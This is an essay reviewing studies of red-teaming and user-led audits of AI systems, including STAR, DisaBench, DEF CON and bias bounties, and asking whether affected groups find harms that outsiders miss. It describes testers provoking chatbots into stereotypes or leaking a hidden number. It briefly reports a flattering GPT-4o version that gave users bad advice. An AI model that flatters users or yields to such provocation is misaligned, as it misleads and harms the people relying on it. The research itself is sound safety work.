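Red-teamers look for harm on purpose and can do so before a company releases a system, whereas a complaint or lawsuit starts with someone the system has already harmed. Anyone affected can file a complaint, but red-teamers, as Dai and colleagues point out, are typically recruited from groups chosen in advance. Whoever picks the testers therefore has a lot of influence over what they find.

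Most red-teaming resembles security work. Microsoft's testers, for example, imitate real attacks on finished products, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). A tester from an affected group may need no technical skill, because she can ask a chatbot ordinary questions, such as how a blind person should fry an egg. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) describes an answer that told the user to touch the hot pan to check whether the egg was done. The tester has to recognize that the answer is dangerous, and a blind cook is likely to see this at once.

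Knowledge of this kind seems scarce among people who test language models for a living. Of the 22 testers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a few had worked with biologists or cognitive scientists on other projects, but none had worked with anyone outside computer science on red-teaming.

### What users find when they go looking

Some users have tested systems without being asked. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) discusses 15 cases. In one, a researcher posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter, and the automatic preview showed only him. Other users then posted their own pictures to test whether the cropping software favored white faces. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) notes that Twitter had already checked its system for bias internally. In another case, a computer engineer noticed that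 Google Translate turned Persian condolences into congratulations when addressed to people in certain countries, such as Lebanon.

Shen and colleagues also describe a company team that spent months removing gender and racial bias from software that captions images. After the launch, the team learned that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as churches. The earlier work may have been competent, but it did not address religion.

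These cases show that users can find things that formal audits miss, but not how often they do. The researchers chose them because they were already known, and nobody counted the suspicions that weren't confirmed. The Apple Card is one of the 15 cases, although New York's regulator later found no unlawful discrimination.

DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, gave 23 ordinary users a more controlled task. Each spent about an hour with Google Images, starting with searches the researchers expected to give biased results, such as one for a librarian that returned mostly white women. Participants typically spotted the expected bias and often noticed others, such as the absence of disabled people from pictures of weddings. They then looked for new examples, and for the next 14 days kept a diary of anything harmful they came across online.

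The diaries produced 160 reports, 74 from everyday use and 86 from deliberate searching, so searching roughly doubled the number of reports. But no experts did the same task for comparison, and the participants knew the study was about harmful bias. Only 84 of the reports contained any sign that an algorithm was responsible.

Lam, Gordon and colleagues came closer to a comparison in *End-User Audits* (2022) by studying Perspective API, which experts had already audited. This software scores how toxic an online comment is. Seventeen people without technical training each rated about 20 comments. A tool called IndieLabel used each person's ratings to predict how they would rate a much larger set, then showed where Perspective's scores differed from the predictions. Participants chose a topic, looked through the differences and wrote a report for the developer. An audit of several topics took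 about half an hour, according to Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022).

The participants found problems that experts had already found, along with some that had received little attention. Perspective's toxicity scores were too low for veiled hate and too high for slurs that the targeted groups had reclaimed. This is good evidence that laypeople can add to an expert audit, but weaker evidence that their backgrounds were the reason, because they also had a new tool that the earlier experts didn't have.

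Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, report that moderation tools still largely fail to tell reclaimed uses of slurs from hateful ones. They also find that attitudes differ within the communities concerned, which makes the fault harder to fix. Lam's participants also disagreed about a slur for people with intellectual disabilities. Some objected to it only when it was used as an insult, while others wanted it gone altogether.

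### Recognizing a harm and provoking one

To find out whether members of a group make better testers, researchers need to compare them with outsiders doing the same job. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) reports such a comparison, which Google DeepMind ran on a chatbot in January 2024. The 225 testers produced 8,360 conversations. Software wrote each tester's instructions by combining elements at random, including a rule to make the chatbot break and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a group to target, defined by race, gender or both. Members of the targeted group carried out half of the attacks on it, and outsiders the other half.

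Members of the group were no better than outsiders at getting the chatbot to break a rule. They did judge the results differently. Raters from the targeted group said that the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of conversations, compared with 41% for other raters. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a gap small enough to be chance. (For the two rules together, the paper puts the outsiders' rate at 30% in its text and 39% in a table. Neither fits the separate rates, so the overall gap is uncertain.)

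Insiders were more likely to object to indirect references and flattering stereotypes, while outsiders were more likely to object when the chatbot didn't challenge a user's offensive remark. A panel of only insiders might therefore also miss some problems.

STAR suggests that lived experience helps people recognize harm, but it didn't test whether that experience also helps them find it. Every tester's brief already named the harm and the group, so nobody had to think of either. The results therefore don't show who would be better at thinking of a missing term, which no brief would mention.

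Even recognizing harm doesn't depend on background in a simple way. Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues showed image search results with known biases to 2,179 people in the US (*Investigating What Factors Influence Users’ Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination*, 2024). The table gives the share who rated each set of results as at least somewhat harmful.

| Search results | Group compared | Members | Everyone else |
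|---|---|---|---|
| Only men for "doctor" or "professor style" | Marginalized genders | 69% | 45% |
| Only heterosexual couples for weddings or romance | Marginalized sexual orientations | 47% | 28% |
| Only white people for "babies" or "CEO" | Marginalized races | 63% | 66% |

The differences for gender and sexual orientation held up after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but participants' race made no significant difference to their ratings of the all-white results. Kingsley and colleagues aren't sure why, but suggest that wide publicity about racism may have made everyone more alert to it. Some participants also judged the all-heterosexual weddings harmless because the couples were of several races, which suggests that people check for the bias they have heard most about. Familiarity with algorithms had no measurable effect.

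I suspect lived experience matters most when recognizing a harm takes knowledge that few outsiders have. *DisaBench*, a study by a team at Microsoft, drew on five online workshops with over 100 disabled people to write 175 questions and requests for three language models. People with disabilities judged the 525 answers and, after another person settled the disagreements, 23.6% counted as harmful. Two automated classifiers, one for content moderation and one for hate speech, caught 1% and 2% of the harmful answers respectively. The usual faults were pity, stereotyping and bad advice, which can all be expressed politely, so these low rates aren't surprising. One answer gave a person with agoraphobia a full list of what might go wrong outdoors.

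The fifth person was an experienced red-teamer without a disability, who the paper reports flagged fewer subtle harms. The difference seems modest. Two people had judged each of the 143 disputed answers, and only one of the two had called it harmful, so their combined rate was 50% by definition. The red-teamer called 57 of these answers harmful, or 40%. One person's judgments can't establish much, and the disabled raters often disagreed with each other. On pity, they agreed barely more often than chance would predict. The workshops also recruited through a network for disabled employees, so they probably included few people whose disabilities keep them out of work.

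### Public events and what their instructions leave out

The best-known public exercise took place at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, in August 2023. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) calls it the largest ever at the time. About 2,200 people tested eight language models, choosing from some 20 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or make a mistake in arithmetic.

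Weidinger and colleagues compared conversations from DEF CON with their own, with an earlier exercise by Anthropic, and with real conversations that users had flagged for undesirable chatbot behavior. They sorted samples from each source by topic, and the percentages below come from their counts.

| Topic | Flagged by real users | DEF CON | Anthropic | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30.1% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
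| Software and image analysis | 13.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Passwords, personal and financial data | 3.4% | 25.0% | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| Crime and other malicious acts | 2.1% | 8.0% | 36.1% | 4.1% |
| Racism and gender bias | 3.8% | 3.2% | 5.7% | 41.7% |

The first two topics account for 44% of what real users flagged and less than 1% of what the three groups of testers tried. Some of this gap is harmless, since people can discover that a chatbot writes faulty code without a red team. Differences in writing style may also have affected the sorting. But the flattering version of GPT-4o hurt people by giving bad advice, and a tester trying to extract a credit card number has no reason to ask for marriage advice.

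STAR's testers concentrated on racism and gender bias because their instructions told them to. Weidinger and colleagues describe the other two exercises as more open-ended, and conclude that open instructions don't give broader coverage. For DEF CON, the list of challenges seems a likelier explanation for the narrow coverage. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) suggest another reason, that testers with little time return to whatever harm is easiest to produce. In the exercises they reviewed, members of the public spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while some expert teams worked for six or seven months. Feffer and colleagues found no exercise that gave members of the public both open instructions and plenty of time, which is probably the arrangement most likely to reveal an omission.

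In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority brought together 54 people from nine Asian countries, many of them specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology, to use their cultural knowledge to test four language models for bias. They found more biased answers in their regional languages than in English. No outsiders attempted the same tests, so it's hard to say how much of this difference came from the testers' knowledge of their cultures and how much from the models' weakness in those languages.

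A bias bounty instead offers outsiders prizes for finding faults. Twitter ran one in 2021, with a top prize of $3,500, on cropping software that its users had complained was racially biased. The winner showed that the software favored faces that looked younger and slimmer, and others found that it tended to crop out people with white hair and to prefer Latin script to Arabic. Twitter's invitation to look for any harm probably helped entrants find problems beyond race. But users' complaints had led Twitter to remove the automatic crop for most pictures in its phone apps before the bounty began.

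### Harms that a session can't reach

Some harms, like the delusions people described on Reddit, take longer to develop than a red-teaming session lasts. In 45 minutes, a tester could see the chatbot agree with one odd belief, but not how a month of such agreement would affect someone.

A single tester, like a single patient, also can't see a disparity between groups. With a chatbot, she can partly get around this by changing one detail and asking again, but answers vary between attempts, so she needs many of them. Suppose a chatbot gives poor career advice to 30% of users who say they are Deaf and to 20% of those who don't. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance, she would need about 290 answers for each group. Software could send the questions automatically, but she would still have to judge nearly 600 answers. IndieLabel reduces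 this work by predicting a person's judgments from a small number of them, if the predictions are accurate.

The larger obstacle is access. Borrowers, like the clinic's patients, are poorly placed to test a system, since they can't apply for the same mortgage posing as ten different people, and false statements on a US mortgage application are a crime. In lending and health care, the systems whose omissions did the most damage were mostly closed to the people they affected. The exception was the UK's liver score, which Sarah Meredith could test with an online calculator. A lender could offer a similar calculator that accepts made-up applicants and doesn't affect anyone's credit record, though the lender would worry about people learning to game the model.

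### The burden on testers and their pay

Asking people to search for insults to their own group burdens them. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured this burden in 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul. Many Koreans regard this group as inferior to graduates of Seoul's best-known universities. Each participant spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to produce stereotypes about people like them. Together they made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful.

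Their distress rose by about one standard deviation. They also became more conscious of stigma and thought less well of their group's standing, although their opinion of themselves didn't change significantly. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five participants whose reactions worried them. One reported a pounding heart and said she accepted what the chatbot said about her instead of disputing it. Yet 14 of the 20 said the session was too short, and many felt they were protecting others. Because the study took its measurements right after the task, it doesn't show how long the distress lasted. It also had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much of the distress any hard task with a chatbot would have caused.

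The researchers also turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma. That was surely right, but the people whom the stereotype had hurt most may therefore not have taken part. Anyone running such an exercise faces the same conflict between protecting testers and hearing from those with the most to tell.

One way to share the burden is to recruit allies. In Kingsley's experiment, people with friends or family of marginalized genders or sexual orientations also tended to rate the biased results as more harmful. Companies often recruit through crowdworking platforms instead. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study of auditing tools designed with teachers in Hawai‘i, warns that this may not give the most productive results.

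Pay affects what testers look for as well as whether they are treated fairly. The Korean participants got $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or about $15 to $19 an hour. DeVos and colleagues paid $5 per diary report up to $30, enough for six reports, but participants sent in seven on average. Paying per finding rewards people for finding many easy faults, while finding one serious omission might take a week of thought. STAR paid for time, at local living-wage rates, so that nobody had a reason to rush. Paying by the hour looks better for finding slow or unfamiliar harms.

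### The charge of security theater

Feffer and colleagues argue that companies and governments present red-teaming as an answer to every worry about AI, and that this verges on "security theater", which reassures people without making them safer. They reviewed six exercises, including DEF CON. All six found problematic behavior, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Only half led to published examples of the findings. Details of the repairs were often missing, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the problems had gone away. Inviting affected people to take part could make the exercises more reassuring without fixing any of these shortcomings.

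The critics want to keep red-teaming. In every case they studied, it exposed harmful behavior that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. They propose a list of questions for organizers to answer before, during and after an exercise. The questions cover which version of the model they are testing and for what risk, who the testers are and what they may overlook, who will see the report, and who is responsible for fixing the problems found. The critics also want organizers to name the important risks that nobody tested.

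Clear answers to those questions would answer most of the charge. A company that publishes its scope can't easily present a test for leaked passwords as a test for everything. Follow-up is harder to secure, because outside testers can recommend a delay to a release but can't order one, and employees who could do more may have reasons not to. OpenAI, for example, released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its own testers' doubts. Disclosure also can't reveal every omission, because an organizer can list only the risks she knows she left out, not the ones that never occurred to her.

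### How much testers miss

None of the studies here measures what share of a system's known omissions affected testers find. DeVos and colleagues came fairly close by using searches with known biases, but they told people what to search for, which tests recognition more than discovery. Kingsley's participants rated biases that the researchers had already chosen. The comparison with conversations that real users flagged shows how little the topics overlapped, but it doesn't count faults. Organizers could apply capture-recapture to two teams' findings, but blind spots shared by both teams would be a problem too.

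Researchers could directly test whether affected people find more faults than outsiders do. They could take an old version of a chatbot with, say, 20 faults established by later complaints and audits, and give both groups the same number of hours, open instructions and no list of harms. If the affected testers found nine faults and the outsiders found five, their detection rates would be 45% and 25%. With only 20 faults, that gap could be due to chance, so the study would need several systems. The April 2025 version of GPT-4o would otherwise be a good candidate, but testers who followed the news would already know what was wrong with it.
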